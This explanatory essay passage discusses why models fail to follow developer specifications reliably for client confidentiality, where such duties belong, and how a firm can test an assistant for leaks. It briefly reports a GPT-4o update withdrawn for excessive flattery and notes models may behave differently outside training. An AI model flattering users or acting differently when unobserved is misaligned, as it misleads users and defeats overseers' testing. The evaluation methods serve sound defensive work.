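Models don't follow written specifications reliably enough for a firm to depend on the text alone. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against their developers' specifications and notes that significant gaps remain despite the developers' promises. It cites, for example, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering.

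OpenAI has its own test suite, Model Spec Evals, which tries to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few scenarios each. Newer models did better, and OpenAI believes most of the improvement is real, though a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. A good overall score says little about client files, since a few scenarios per statement can't test many ways of leaking a secret. OpenAI gives several reasons why models fall short:

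- Training may lag behind a change in the text.
- Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it.
- No training process covers every situation.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently somewhere new.

The draft clause will probably help less when a company pastes it into its assistant's instructions than when a developer trains a model on it. In CI-Work, a general instruction to withhold sensitive information helped only modestly. Goel and Gurevych had more success telling the model to consider the recipient first. Their instruction is a fixed rule about when to use judgment, which seems better than relying on rules or judgment alone. Firm rules make sense for questions that a contract or statute settles, such as whether the rival may have the drawing, while judgment is better for deciding how much to tell a customer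 about a late delivery.

### Which duties belong elsewhere

OpenAI points out that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. A confidentiality clause can't set how long a provider keeps its logs, for instance, because the model has no control over that.

| Duty | Best place for it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out details the recipient doesn't need | The model's behavior | It depends on the message, and no access list can anticipate every message. |
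| Notice a marking and ask about it | The model's behavior | Software can miss dimensions that someone has copied out of a marked drawing. |
| Keep two clients' files apart | Access controls | The assistant can't reveal a file it can't open. |
| Keep military data from unauthorized foreign staff | Export law, enforced by access controls | The company can check nationality and the assistant can't. |
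| Don't train on files or keep them too long | Contract with the provider | The provider runs the training and the storage. |
| Decide who may receive a client's design | Contract with the client | Only the client can give permission. |
| Report a danger to a regulator | People, with legal protection | A person can investigate first and answer for a mistake. |

Some products already combine several of these measures. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) describes agents that work continuously for their owners. Each agent has its own computer and can reach only the apps that the user connects. Users can write custom rules, and a separate check runs before an agent acts. For the blade supplier, the choice of connected apps probably matters most, because it limits the damage when the model misjudges something.

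### Testing compliance

A company could test the draft clause with pairs of tasks that differ in one respect. For the rule on recipients, it could ask the assistant to explain the bent blades once for the supplier's own quality manager and once for the customer. The holding temperature should appear only in the explanation for the quality manager. For markings, it could remove the confidentiality notice from a drawing but leave the customer's name on it, and see whether the assistant still asks before sending the drawing to someone new.

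Carry-over between clients is harder to test because the leak may contain no copied text. The consultant could have the assistant write the second client's report many times, half the time with the first client's files in memory and half without. A metallurgist who doesn't know which reports are which could record the cooling rate each one recommends. If the reports written with the files are consistently closer to the first client's rate than the others, the assistant is using the secret, even if it never mentions it.

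The testers should also count unnecessary questions and omissions. People who had no part in training the model or writing its instructions should write the scenarios, and the company should repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

A clean result means less than it appears to unless the test is large. Setting the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent tests, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% gives the highest leak rate p that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

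(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a supplier that sends 12,000 messages a year would have about 120 leaks. To lower the upper limit to 12 leaks a year, it would need about 3,000 tests without a leak, using messages like its real ones.
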